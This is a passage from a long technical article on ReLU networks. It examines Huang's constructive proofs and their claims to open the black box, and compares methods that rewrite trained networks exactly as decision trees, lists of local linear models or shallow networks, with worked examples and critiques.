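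The second repair concerns the bias. To cut at $x = -1$ instead of $x = 0$, the second-layer unit becomes $\max(0, 10h_2 - 10h_1 + 1)$. This equals 1 at the origin, so the unit switches on for the points that the first layer had excluded. The remedy in *Theoretical Exploration of Solutions of Feedforward ReLU networks* (Huang, 2022), called the interference-avoiding principle, is to add a first-layer unit that is on only for the excluded points, here $h_3 = \max(0, -y)$, and give it a large negative weight in the second-layer unit. With the term $-5h_3$, the sum at (2, −1) is $0 + 1 - 5 = -4$, so the unit stays off. The upper points are unaffected because $h_3 = 0$ there.

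### From a decision tree to a network

Repeating the step gives a decision tree, which is a procedure that asks yes-or-no questions in sequence until it reaches an end point, or leaf, with an answer. Here each question is which side of a hyperplane the input lies on. Huang proves that for any finite set of points in two classes, some ReLU network classifies them as such a tree does. The proof builds the network as follows:

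1. Find a decision tree that classifies all the points correctly. One always exists as long as no point carries both labels, because enough cuts will isolate every point.
2. For each question, put $2n$ units in the next layer. Half of them pass on the points on one side of the hyperplane and exclude the rest. The other half have the same weights and biases with opposite signs, and do the reverse.
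3. When some points reach a leaf early, use one unit in each remaining layer to carry the result forward.
4. In the last hidden layer, only the units belonging to one leaf are on for any given data point. Choose the output weights leaf by leaf, so that the output is zero for one class and positive for the other.

With two inputs, the first question takes four units, and the two questions at the next level take eight. The bias matters most in the second step. Reversing the signs also reverses the bias, so unless the bias is zero, one of the two groups will switch on for points that an earlier layer excluded. The construction works for trees in general only with the 2022 remedy.

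For more than two classes, Huang builds one such network per class to separate that class from all the others, and places the networks side by side. Huang calls the result a forest because a forest is a sum of trees, and cites work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who found that decision trees generalise poorly to variations missing from their training data and that forests do not have this limitation. Huang concludes that since deep learning can do what forests do, "its generalization ability can be assured".

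This does not follow. Forests that generalise well combine many different trees that answer the same question, so the trees' errors can offset one another. But in this construction, a single tree decides whether a point belongs to a given class. Like the universality theorems, the construction covers randomly shuffled labels, which contain no pattern to generalise. Even a network copied from an excellent forest matches it only on the data points in the proof. A new input may fall in one of the thin wedges between hyperplanes, where the network's answer can differ from the forest's.

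### Functions that are constant on boxes

The other half of the 2019 paper uses Haar wavelets to approximate continuous functions. A Haar wavelet is a step function that equals 1 on one half of an interval, −1 on the other half and 0 elsewhere. Sums of stretched and shifted Haar wavelets, and of their counterparts in higher dimensions, can come close to any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain. Such a sum is constant on each of a finite number of boxes, so Huang only needs a network that can produce a chosen value on each box.

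A box in $n$ dimensions has $2n$ sides, and each side gets a hidden layer of $n$ units. Each unit defines a hyperplane. One hyperplane in the layer is parallel to the side, and the others are slightly tilted. Together, the units pass on signals from points in the box and block signals from the boxes beyond that side. A rectangle therefore needs four layers of two units each. After the fourth layer, only points in a polygon slightly larger than the rectangle still produce a signal. Rotating each tilted line towards the other line in its layer shrinks the polygon until it fits the rectangle as closely as desired.

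The network must then output the box's constant value. Huang says that the output should be "normalized" to this value, but the units described so far cannot do this, because the $n$ signals leaving the last layer vary with the input's position inside the box, and so does any weighted sum of them unless all the weights are zero. Adding one unit to that layer solves the problem. For example, with a single input, $\max(0, x + \delta) - \max(0, x)$ equals $\delta$ for every $x \ge 0$, so dividing by $\delta$ gives a constant 1. Huang (2026), in *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks*, therefore requires at least $n + 1$ units in the last hidden layer.

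Some error remains in the sliver between the box and the polygon. The total error there is at most a constant times the sliver's area, which can be made as small as one likes, so the approximation is accurate on average. But a ReLU network's output is continuous and cannot reproduce a jump between two boxes, so the error stays large at some points near the jump, however thin the sliver is. The universal approximation theorem gives a stronger guarantee, that the error is small at every input.

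For $m$ boxes, the construction uses $2n$ hidden layers with $m \times n$ units in each, leaving aside the extra units for the constants:

| Inputs | Boxes | Hidden layers | Units per layer | Hidden units in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4 | 200 | 800 |
| 10 | 10 intervals per axis, so $10^{10}$ | 20 | $10^{11}$ | $2 \times 10^{12}$ |

The second network is another lookup table, with a separate set of units for each entry. It needs two trillion units to store ten billion values, and it has about 22 trillion weights and biases, even with no connections between the parts that handle different boxes. Making the boxes smaller adds units to every layer, but the number of layers stays at $2n$. So depth does not save units here, although it does for the sawtooth.

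### The argument from construction to transparency

Huang's 2019 paper makes a modest claim about the black box. Its summary calls the results "related" to the problem and hopes that they will help. We can build a bolder argument from the same material:

1. For any finite set of labelled points, some ReLU network classifies the points by dividing the input space step by step.
2. We can state the job of every unit in that network.
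3. A trained ReLU network also divides its input space into regions and computes one affine function on each.
4. So the units of a trained network do the kinds of jobs that the construction gives to its units.
5. Anyone who knows what jobs the units do understands how the network works.
6. So trained ReLU networks are not black boxes.

With the corrections above, the first premise is a theorem. The second is true because the designer chose what each unit does. The third is true of every ReLU network, including an untrained one with random weights. The argument therefore depends mainly on the step from the third premise to the fourth.

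Huang does offer some support for this step. If a layer has $n$ units and an invertible weight matrix, then the inputs that switch on all $n$ units reach the next layer through an affine map that loses no information, whether or not anyone designed the layer. The 2022 paper adds a proof that a random weight matrix is invertible with probability 1. Huang infers from this that training will reach the constructed solutions more easily.

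But the construction also needs the remaining points to switch all $n$ units off. Nearly every point does this if the hyperplanes almost coincide, but very few do if the hyperplanes have random directions. Suppose that a layer has ten inputs and ten units, with no biases and with weights drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric around zero. A given input then switches each unit on with probability one half, so the chance that it switches all ten on or all ten off is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2 percent. Otherwise, some units are on and others are off, and the layer neither excludes the input nor passes it on in the way the construction requires. Training might make the hyperplanes nearly coincide, but only experiments can show whether it does. Finding that the weight matrices are invertible would not settle this, because nearly all weight matrices are invertible, whatever the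 network is doing.

The proof starts from a tree and ends with a network, but the 2019 paper gives no method for turning learned weights into a tree. Others have since turned trained networks into trees in a different way.

There is also more than one possible construction. Huang sorts the proofs about ReLU networks into four families, which build their target from hinge-shaped functions, polynomials, wavelets, or directly from linear or constant pieces. Many of these proofs reach the same targets by different mechanisms, as the two hand-sized networks did, so finding one construction does not show which mechanism training has produced.

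Huang acknowledges in the 2022 paper that all four families, including the 2020 construction, are "far from being those used in engineering". Most rely on architectures that nobody had applied, and many contain subnetworks with fixed weights that rarely occur in practice. One can adapt the 2020 network to ordinary layers of equal width, but Huang calls the result "too specially designed and not easily encountered in practice".

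In the 2022 paper, Huang looks instead for solutions that rest on very simple rules, expecting that training will probably find them. One example is the autoencoder, a network made up of an encoder that compresses an input into a few numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the input from them. Huang proves that if the encoder gives every item in a finite data set a different code, some decoder with layers of increasing width can recover all the items. Real decoders often have this shape. However, the theorem also holds for an encoder that assigns distinct codes at random, so it can't explain why a trained decoder also reconstructs images that were not in its training data.

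Even if a trained network did carry out one of these trees, the fifth premise would be too strong. Each question in the tree is whether a weighted sum of all the inputs exceeds a threshold, so a picture with 784 pixels requires 784 weights per question. We would know that a certain group of units separates some training pictures from others, but not what the pictures on each side have in common. An engineer would also need to know that to predict the effect of a new kind of picture.

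### Reading the weights of a shallow network

In later work, Huang starts from trained networks. *On the Principles of ReLU Networks with One Hidden Layer* (Huang, 2024) divides the black-box problem into two parts: how the solution found by training works, and how to obtain a desired solution deterministically instead of by trial and error. The paper addresses the first part for the simplest architecture.

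For networks with a single input, the explanation is complete. A unit that contributes $\lambda \max(0, wx + b)$ to the output bends the graph at $x = -b/w$, a point that Huang calls a knot. As $x$ passes the knot from left to right, the slope changes by $\lambda |w|$. If $\lambda = -3$ and $w = 1$, for example, a slope of 1 before the knot becomes −2 after it. So a reader can work out the whole function from the weights, starting at the left end of the graph. Huang trained networks with nine hidden units on functions with four linear pieces. In one of the three runs shown, only five units were active anywhere on the interval, the theoretical minimum for four pieces. Reading the weights this way shows what each learned weight contributes, but it also works for untrained weights.

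With two or more inputs, there is no single left-to-right order in which to add up the changes. Huang instead uses what the paper calls a strict partial order of knots, where the knots are now hyperplanes. This is a chain of neighbouring regions where each step switches on one more unit and the units further along stay off. Each new unit's output weight can then set the function on the region it opens without changing the function on earlier regions. A network usually needs several chains, and some units face the opposite way, switching off along the chain instead of on. Huang shows how to adjust the other weights to allow for this.

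For regions that are not on any chain, Huang uses a principle called continuity restriction. Suppose the lines $x = 0$ and $y = 0$ divide the plane into quarters, and the network outputs 0 in the lower left, $2x$ in the lower right and $3y$ in the upper left. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so in the upper right it must equal $2x$ along the border with the lower right and $3y$ along the border with the upper left. The only affine function that does so is $2x + 3y$, so the fourth function needs no weights of its own once the other three are set.

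Huang presents this as efficient, since a few weights determine the functions on many regions. But it also restricts those functions, which one of the paper's main theorems overlooks. The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer in which every unit that cuts the unit cube does so along a grid parallel to the axes. According to the theorem, such a network can approximate any function with continuous derivatives, using about $n\zeta^{1/n} + 1$ units for $\zeta$ boxes. For the ten billion boxes in the table above, that would be 101 units.

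The product $xy$ on the unit square is a counterexample to the theorem. The paper itself proves that, on a two-dimensional grid, continuity restriction makes the functions along the bottom row and the left column determine all the others. Since $xy$ is zero along the bottom and left edges, a network that fits it closely there must also output nearly zero at (1, 1), where the target equals 1. Networks of this kind can only add a function of $x$ to a function of $y$. The counterexample invalidates this proof of universality and the count of 101 units, but not universality itself, because ReLU networks with boundaries in other directions can approximate $xy$. The 2026 paper relies on the same faulty lemma for its own approximation theorem.

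The trained examples with two inputs do not depend on that theorem. Huang trained networks with 20 hidden units on three smooth functions and drew the lines along which the units switch on or off. For the target $16(x^3 + y^3) + 3$, eight of the lines form two chains of four that cross like a bent grid. Three more units are on over all or nearly all of the square, and together they produce the function on the starting region. This target suits a grid because it is the sum of a function of $x$ and a function of $y$. For the other two targets, Huang has to combine several overlapping grids and some extra regions.

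### Paths and bent boundaries in deep networks

The 2026 paper extends the account to several hidden layers. Its central notion is the path, meaning the units that are on for a given region and the connections between them. A knot is now a piece of the boundary between two neighbouring regions. Crossing it normally switches one unit on or off, so the paths on the two sides differ by that unit.

The network computed by hand at the start shows how depth changes a unit's boundary. Its second-layer unit $k_1$ computes $\max(0, y - \max(0, x))$, which switches at $y = 0$ where $x$ is negative and at $y = x$ where $x$ is positive. So its boundary is a line with a bend at $x = 0$, where the first-layer unit $h_1$ switches on and adds $-x$ to the sum entering $k_1$. Huang proves that, in general, the boundary of a deep unit can change direction where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier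 layer. With enough bends, it can even close into a polygon.

A second result gives the change in the network's output. Suppose that a unit with input sum $w \cdot x + b$ switches on as we cross a knot. The output then changes by

$$\lambda\,(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $\lambda$ depends on the routes from this unit to the output through units that are on. For each route, multiply the weights along it, then add up the products. In the small network, moving from the upper left quarter into the wedge $0 < x < y$ switches on $h_1$. The only open route from $h_1$ to the output passes through $k_1$, with weights −1 and 1, so $\lambda = -1$ and the output changes from 0 to $-x$, as it should.

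These relations hold for any weights, whether a person chose them or training produced them. They give exact information about a trained network that the 2019 construction did not. If one weight changes slightly, we can calculate how the function changes on each nearby region.

### Two trained networks explained after the fact

To test the theory, Huang trained a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of six units, which has just over a hundred weights and biases. The target function was $(x - 0.6)^2 + (y - 0.3)^2$, sampled at points 0.1 apart on the unit square. The initial weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and training ran for 5,000 iterations. Huang then mapped the regions by checking which units were active at about 250,000 points, spaced 0.002 apart, and marking where the set of active units changed between neighboring points.

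Huang starts from one region on this map, where units that are on over the whole square produce the function. From there, Huang follows five chains of knots to other regions, choosing weights along the way. For instance, switching on the fifth unit of the first layer sets the function on one new region, and continuity restriction then determines it on four more. The same unit also bends the boundary of another unit, so its output weights must produce both the right function and the right bend. This gives two linear equations with up to six unknowns, which normally have a solution. In a second pass, Huang reverses the units that face the other way in the trained network and recalculates the weights that each reversal affects. A person could have followed this recipe to produce the same map and the same function. Huang explains a second network, trained with the same settings on a piecewise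 linear target, more briefly, using four chains.

This is a clear advance on the 2019 work, because the network has an ordinary fully connected architecture and nobody arranged its hyperplanes in advance. But Huang looks for chains among the regions only after training has produced them, and the target function plays no further part. One could apply the same procedure to the regions of an untrained network with random weights, so its success does not show what training has achieved.

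It is also hard to say what would count as a failure of the theory. Huang warns that a theorem "may not strictly fit the experimental solution" to which the paper applies it, but adds that a simple generalisation or modification usually solves the problem. That may well be true in these two cases, but the paper does not say in advance which modifications it allows, so a poor fit need not count against the theory.

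The theory does not predict which map training will reach, either. A second run from different starting weights may end with different regions, and the theory would describe those equally well. That leaves open the second part of the black-box problem as Huang defined it in 2024. The 2026 paper leaves constructing a good solution directly from the data to future research. It also suggests that flexible boundaries help deep networks generalise by following the shape of the data more closely, but the two examples do not measure generalisation.

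The map can be drawn on paper because the network has only two inputs. The method applies to any number of inputs in principle, but at the same spacing a network with ten inputs would require about $10^{27}$ points. Even for the small network, some obvious questions about the mechanism remain. The target is the sum of a function of $x$ and a function of $y$, but Huang accounts for the regions one after another and does not address whether the network computes the two squares separately and adds them at the end or mixes $x$ and $y from the first layer on. The directions of the first-layer boundaries would provide a clue.

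The abstract nevertheless says that the black box of these networks "is revealed", in the sense that combinations of a few simple principles can yield the solutions that training finds. Huang is more careful in the discussion, writing that the framework is finished if the principles can derive or explain every concrete solution, and that otherwise more mechanisms remain to be discovered. Two worked examples cannot settle whether they can. The 2024 paper lists as an open problem whether, even for a single hidden layer, the principles cover all the regions of every possible arrangement of hyperplanes.

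## Exact rewriting of trained networks as trees and local linear models

Huang's later papers explain trained networks by hand, one region at a time. Other researchers have written programs that do this automatically. The programs convert a network's learned weights into another exact description of the same function, such as a decision tree, a list of linear models or a network with fewer layers. Because this rewriting starts from learned weights, it answers one objection to the constructions, which is that somebody designed their weights.

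### From an activation pattern to a single matrix

All of these programs rely on the same algebra. Let $W_i$ and $b_i$ be the weights and biases of layer $i$, and let $h_{i-1}$ be the layer's input vector, with $h_0 = x$. The sums entering the layer's units are $z_i = W_i h_{i-1} + b_i$. For a given input, let $A_i$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Applying the ReLU is then the same as multiplying by $A_i$, so $h_i = A_i z_i$.

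The matrices $A_i$ change only when a unit switches. Within one region they are constant, so the layers multiply together, and the sums in every layer are an affine function of the original input, $z_i = D_i x + c_i$, where

$$D_1 = W_1, \quad D_{i+1} = W_{i+1} A_i D_i, \qquad c_1 = b_1, \quad c_{i+1} = W_{i+1} A_i c_i + b_{i+1}.$$

At the last layer, these formulas give the network's output. We call $D_i$ the effective matrix of layer $i$, following *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022).

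The network computed by hand at the start has no biases, and on the input (1, 3) its activation pattern is 110 110. The effective matrix of its second layer is

$$D_2 = W_2 A_1 W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

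The output layer has weights $(1, -1, 1)$, and multiplying them by $A_2 D_2$ gives $(-1, 0)$. The network therefore computes $-x$ in this region, which matches the earlier calculation.

The rows of $D_2$ also show when the second-layer units switch. The top row gives the condition for $k_1$, which is $-x + y > 0$. Where $h_1$ is off, the row becomes $(0, 1)$ and the condition becomes $y > 0$, which accounts for the bend in this unit's boundary. The condition for a deep unit thus depends on which earlier units are on, so the network can be written as a decision tree. The first unit's condition is at the top, and each later unit has its own level. Each condition is written in terms of the input, using the effective matrix that matches the answers to the conditions above it. Each leaf holds one affine function.

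A network with $N$ ReLU units converts to a tree with $N$ levels and up to $2^N$ leaves, though no input may reach most of them, as in the hand-sized network. This conversion works for any weights, unlike Huang's 2019 construction.

### A trained network for squares

Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute $y = x^2$. Each unit can be in one of two states, so the tree has 16 possible leaves. With a single input, every condition compares $x$ with a threshold, and many combinations of answers contradict one another. No number is both below −1.16 and above 0.32, for example. Removing the impossible branches leaves five:

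| Inputs | Output of the network |
|---|---|
| $x$ below −1.16 | $-3.67x - 3.22$ |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | $-1.00x - 0.12$ |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | $2.37x - 0.50$ |
| 0.32 to 1 | $0.55x + 0.09$ |
| $x$ above 1 | $3.47x - 2.83$ |

The network's output is continuous, so neighbouring pieces should agree at the thresholds. At −1.16 both formulas give 1.04. At 0.11 they give −0.23 and −0.24, at 0.32 they give 0.26 and 0.27, and at 1 both give 0.64. The small gaps come from rounding the coefficients.

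At $x = 0.11$ the network outputs about −0.23, although no square is negative. Solving the two neighbouring formulas for zero shows that the output is negative for every $x$ between about −0.12 and 0.21. At $x = 5$ the network gives $3.47 \times 5 - 2.83 = 14.52$ instead of 25, and the error keeps growing as $x$ increases because the last piece is a straight line. At $x = -5$ the output is 15.13, so the network, unlike $x^2$, is not symmetric about zero. Its slope also drops from 2.37 to 0.55 at $x = 0.32$, whereas the slope of $x^2$ always increases.

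Anyone could have found these errors by testing enough inputs. The five formulas also guarantee that nothing else happens between those inputs, but they do not show how the four hidden units combine to produce the pieces.

This tree is easy to read because it has one input and five leaves. Aytekin points out that if the first layer has 64 filters (the units in an image network), the tree already has $2^{64}$ branches, or about 18 quintillion. When the network has few inputs, most branches can never be reached. With two inputs, for example, 64 straight lines divide the plane into at most 2,081 parts. But with 64 or more inputs and linearly independent weights, every combination of units being on or off occurs for some input.

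In the first version of the abstract, posted on 11 October 2022, Aytekin wrote that the equivalence shows networks to be "interpretable by design" and makes the black-box understanding "obsolete". The third version, posted two weeks later, extends the equivalence to more activation functions but drops that conclusion and presents the work only as a step towards tackling the black-box problem. The later wording fits the evidence better, because a tree too large to store or read doesn't make the network any clearer to an engineer.

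### Five methods compared

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) had already shown this equivalence in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, where they rewrote trained networks as lists of linear classifiers with a method called OpenBox. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, by Agus Sudjianto and colleagues (2020), turned the same idea into a toolkit called Aletheia. Villani and Schoots (2023), in *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, converted the list back into a network with three hidden layers. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, built trees with a faster program called RENTT. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, used the linear model of a selected part of the network instead of rewriting all of it.

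| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Largest network tested | What counts as an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBox, Chu and colleagues | A network with piecewise linear units and its training data | A linear classifier for each region that the data reach | 22 hidden units | The weights of the classifier and of the region's borders |
| Aletheia, Sudjianto and colleagues | A ReLU network and its training data | A linear model and summary statistics for each region that the data reach | 160 hidden units | Coefficients, read as in a regression |
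| Shallow rewriting, Villani and Schoots | The weights of a ReLU network | A network with three hidden layers and some infinite weights | 16 hidden units in the trained example | A region's linear model, each input's share of the output, and a box around the region |
| RENTT, Monke and colleagues | A network and a data set | A tree with the branches that the data reach | 96 hidden units in the tests of explanations | The slope for each input, and the slope times the input |
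| Pathwise explanation, Lim and colleagues | A ReLU network, a picture and a class | A linear model of selected units | VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights | A map of the pixels that count for or against the class |

### Lists of linear models

Chu and colleagues require an interpretation to match the network exactly and to be similar for similar inputs. Their method, OpenBox, runs each training example through the network. Whenever a new activation pattern appears, it computes the effective matrix and adds a classifier to its list. It doesn't have to search through all the possible patterns, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of examples and the number of inputs. One test network had two inputs and 22 hidden units, which allow more than four million patterns, but the 20,000 training examples used only 266.

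The explanation of a single decision consists of the local classifier's weights, which give the influence of each input on each class, and the weights in the inequalities that border the region, which show why the input belongs there. Chu and colleagues compared their method, OpenBox, with LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs on slightly altered copies of an input. On two tasks with pictures of clothing, OpenBox reproduced the network's probabilities exactly, while LIME's estimates differed and sometimes fell outside the range from 0 to 1. For about half of the pictures, OpenBox also gave the same explanation for the picture and its nearest neighbour.

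That consistency holds only within a region, so two almost equal inputs can receive opposite explanations if a threshold separates them. In the network for squares, the coefficient of $x$ is −1.00 at the input 0.10 and 2.37 at 0.12. Both coefficients are correct, because the graph turns upwards at the threshold, 0.11.

Pictures raise a separate difficulty about what the inputs mean. In a network trained to tell ankle boots from bags, the local weights clearly marked the heel and ankle. A network trained to tell coats from pullovers was more accurate than an ordinary linear classifier, but its weights were cluttered and hard to read. Chu and colleagues then trained another network whose weights were constrained to be non-negative and mostly zero. Its local weights clearly marked collars and shoulders, and its accuracy on new pictures was 86.7 percent, compared with 86.8 percent without the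 constraint. The rewriting method was the same in both cases, so the gain in clarity came from training a different network. The constrained network also put 7,874 of its 8,000 training pictures into a single region, so it was a linear classifier for most pictures.

The weights did help diagnose errors. The constrained network mistook one coat for a pullover because a scattered mosaic pattern on the cloth matched more of the weights for pullovers. Chu's group changed the predictions more by blanking out the pixels with the largest weights than by blanking out the pixels that LIME ranked highest.

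Sudjianto and colleagues examine the local models as a bank's statisticians would examine a regression. For each region, Aletheia reports the number of training examples, their average outcome, and how well the region's linear model predicts inside and outside the region. Plots show how each input's coefficient varies across regions. A coefficient that is large and positive nearly everywhere suggests a dependable effect, while one that changes sign suggests a curved relationship or an interaction with another input.

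The reports also showed that a network with four hidden layers of 40 units, trained on about 7,900 examples from a credit data set with 35 inputs, used 7,423 different linear models. In 98.2 percent of the regions, there was only one example or all the examples had the same outcome. Sudjianto and colleagues consider the models in these regions unreliable and leave them out of some plots.

The exact description is also longer than the network, which has 6,401 weights and biases. The 7,423 linear models, one for each region, each have 35 coefficients and a constant. Together they contain 267,228 numbers, not counting those needed to describe the borders of the regions.

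Aletheia shortens the list by grouping nearby regions that have similar coefficients and fitting a new linear model to the data in each group. On the credit data, only one group remained, so an ordinary logistic regression could replace the network. Over 100 repeated runs, the merged model ranked applicants slightly better than the network, with an average score of 0.805 against 0.800, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This result helps in choosing between the two models, but the merged model is not a rewriting of the network, because its coefficients come from a new fit. On points arranged in two concentric circles, merging lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.872.

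The strongest example of the method is a study of home loans. The network had 55 inputs and two hidden layers of five units, and the training data fell into 62 regions. Merging reduced these to three: one with mostly defaulting borrowers, one with mostly reliable borrowers, and a mixed one with 85 percent of the loans. The ranking score on new loans rose from 0.832 to 0.839. Credit officers could recognise the groups and check the coefficients against what they knew about lending. They could do this because they already understood inputs such as credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, and because merging had drastically simplified the model, which no longer matched the network exactly.

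### A shallow network with infinite weights

Villani and Schoots aim for all the regions, whether or not any data fall in them. Their program goes through the possible activation patterns and checks whether any input satisfies the inequalities that a pattern requires. Standard methods for linear programming can answer this. If one layer's part of a pattern is impossible, the program discards every pattern that contains it. It then builds a network with three hidden layers:

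1. The first layer passes on the input. It also has a unit for each border condition, which outputs zero if the input meets the condition and a positive number if it does not.
2. The second layer adds up the violations for each region. The total is zero for the region that contains the input.
3. The third layer computes the linear models of all the regions at once and subtracts infinity times the total violation from each. Only the model with no violation survives the ReLU, and the output layer passes it on.

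A large finite number cannot replace infinity, because an input can be arbitrarily close to a neighbouring region and violate that region's conditions by an arbitrarily small amount. The method also requires infinity times zero to equal zero. Villani and Schoots note that Python has a constant for infinity, but its product with zero is undefined in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the program must handle this case separately.

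The theorem also needs a small correction, because the equality holds everywhere except on the borders between regions. An input exactly on a border violates neither region's conditions, so the network adds the outputs of both linear models. For the five pieces of Aytekin's function, the output at $x = 1$ would be 1.28 instead of 0.64.

With $n$ inputs, $m$ outputs, $p$ regions and $k$ border conditions, the hidden layers have $2n + k$, $2n + p$ and $2pm$ units. The five pieces have eight border conditions, since each threshold limits one piece from above and another from below. The layers therefore have 10, 7 and 10 units, 27 in all, compared with four in Aytekin's network. Villani and Schoots call the result a "white-box" network, and we can say what each unit does. But it is another lookup table, with a linear function in each entry and separate units for every region.

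On networks with random weights, the time needed to find the regions grew exponentially with the number of units, reaching about 100 seconds with six units in one of the first two layers and five in the other. The trained example had layers of 5, 7 and 4 units and used two measurements of iris flowers. The test flowers fell into five regions, and Villani and Schoots summarise each region by the smallest box that contains it. They acknowledge that these short descriptions are less faithful, because an accurate description would have to list many hyperplanes.

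The linear models also simplify the calculation of SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging the effects of masking different sets of them. Programs usually have to estimate these values. Within a region where the coefficient of input $i$ is $\alpha_i$, the exact value is

$$\phi_i = \alpha_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i),$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average of that input over comparison cases from the same region. For Aytekin's function, if the average input above 1 is 2, then an input of 3 has a SHAP value of 3.47. The formula accounts for the difference between this output and the region's average. It does not explain why the input fell into this region and not another, which may have been what decided the outcome.

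### Faster trees and the meaning of importance

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, presented two ways to turn a network into a tree. The first converts the network exactly, layer by layer. The second trains a new tree to imitate the network, starting from the relationship between the network's last hidden layer and its outputs. The exact tree was more faithful to the network but less compact.

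Monke and colleagues make the exact conversion practical for larger networks by building only the branches that the data reach. They also extend the algebra to convolutional and recurrent networks. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights across an image, becomes a large matrix with repeated entries. A layer that passes on the largest of several numbers becomes a series of pairwise comparisons. In a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, each unit needs a level of the tree for every time step.

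On three small classification data sets, RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5, and its memory use as the power 1.7 to 1.9. For the exact program by Nguyen and colleagues, the powers were about 19 for time and 8.7 for memory. Monke and colleagues extended the fitted lines to 10,000 hidden units and estimated that RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, while the older program would take more than $10^{49}$ years. These projections go well beyond some of the measurements, which were made on a computer with 96 gigabytes of memory.

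However, an input with a new activation pattern has no branch in the tree, so the program must add one by running the input through the network's weights, as OpenBox also does. The tree is therefore a record of how the network treated a particular data set, and one still needs the network to process inputs with new patterns.

Monke and colleagues concede that their trees are about as complex as the networks, so the trees' interpretability "remains theoretical" without further simplification. They simplify by reporting an effect and a contribution for each input. The effect is the input's coefficient in the local linear model, and the contribution is that coefficient times the input's value. In the network for squares, the effect at $x = 5$ is 3.47 and the contribution is 17.35, and adding the constant −2.83 gives the output. Both numbers are exact, but they measure different things, and there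 is no particular reason to treat either one as the importance of $x$.

Averaging over regions can also mislead. For a network that computes the absolute value of its input, RENTT correctly finds a slope of −1 below zero and 1 above it. The global effect averages the slopes of all regions, which gives zero even though the input completely determines the output. The global contribution avoids this by averaging absolute values.

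Because the tree and the network have the same outputs, Monke and colleagues could also test whether other methods explain both in the same way. On several classification tasks, the explanations differed. For a method called BreakDown, the average difference on the iris data was 226 percent of the typical importance. This is puzzling because BreakDown, LIME and SHAP, as used here, work from a model's inputs and outputs, so their explanations of the two models should differ only through random sampling. Monke and colleagues suggest, among other causes, that most inputs had an importance near zero, which inflates relative errors. The result is a reason to be careful with these tools, but it does not show that the tree captures what people want from an explanation.

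### Explaining with part of the network

Lim and colleagues criticise the use of the whole activation pattern because it can merge contributions that pull in opposite directions. In their small example,

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 4), \quad y = \max(0,\, h_1 - h_2 + 2) - 1.$$

A positive output means one class and a negative output the other. At the input (1, 4), all the units are on and the output is 3. Multiplying the layers together gives $y = 5 - 2x_1$. The formula doesn't include $x_2$ because $x_2$ raises the output through $h_1$ and lowers it by the same amount through $h_2$. Lim's group keeps only the path through $h_1$, which supports the positive class, so the explanation becomes $-x_1 + x_2$ plus a constant, and $x_2$ counts in favour of the decision.

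The full linear model correctly predicts the effect of a small change. If $x_2$ rises to 4.1, for example, the output stays at 3. But the two separate paths show more about the mechanism, because their contributions cancel in the effective matrix. The pathwise method finds these paths, which the exact rewriting loses, but it reports only the one that favours the chosen class.

In a large network, the program starts at the last hidden layer and estimates how strongly each unit supports the chosen class over the others. It keeps a limited number of the strongest units and repeats this for earlier layers. Lim and colleagues applied the program to VGG-16, adapted to ten classes of pictures. For a picture of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another the ears. The network classified a picture of a praying mantis as a prison, and the path for "prison" highlighted a background that resembled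 bars.

They also measured the quality of such maps by inserting pixels in order of importance and recording how quickly the network became confident in the class. The pathwise maps scored 0.936, the best of the seven methods. In a second test, which deleted the important pixels and where lower scores are better, the pathwise maps scored 0.179, slightly worse than two other methods.

Two of the competing methods were the exact local model in other forms. Lim and colleagues point out that the coefficients of the local linear model are the gradient of the output, which the saliency method of 2013 already used to explain image classifiers. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives the same contributions as the local model. One backward pass through the network therefore gives an exact linear explanation for a single picture, so there is no need to build a list or a tree. These two methods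 came last in the insertion test, with scores of 0.822 and 0.883.

An exact explanation can score badly in such a test because it is exact only within its region, and inserting or deleting many pixels takes the picture far outside that region. In the network for squares, for example, the local formula at $x = 0.5$ is $0.55x + 0.09$. At $x = 2$ this formula gives 1.19, but the network gives 4.11.

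### Using the pieces to prove things

With a complete set of regions, we can prove facts about every possible input, which no sample of inputs can do. A linear function on an interval takes its lowest value at one of the ends, so we can tell whether the network for squares ever gives a negative output by checking the slopes of the two outer pieces and the output at each threshold. With more inputs, linear programming finds the lowest value on each region.

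A lender might want proof that a higher credit score never raises an applicant's predicted risk. Since the network's output is continuous, it is enough to show that the credit score's coefficient is zero or negative in every region. Aletheia does only part of this check, because it lists only the regions that contain training data. The home-loan network has ten hidden units and therefore at most 1,024 activation patterns, so a search like that of Villani and Schoots could cover them all. An exhaustive search is infeasible for networks with thousands of units.

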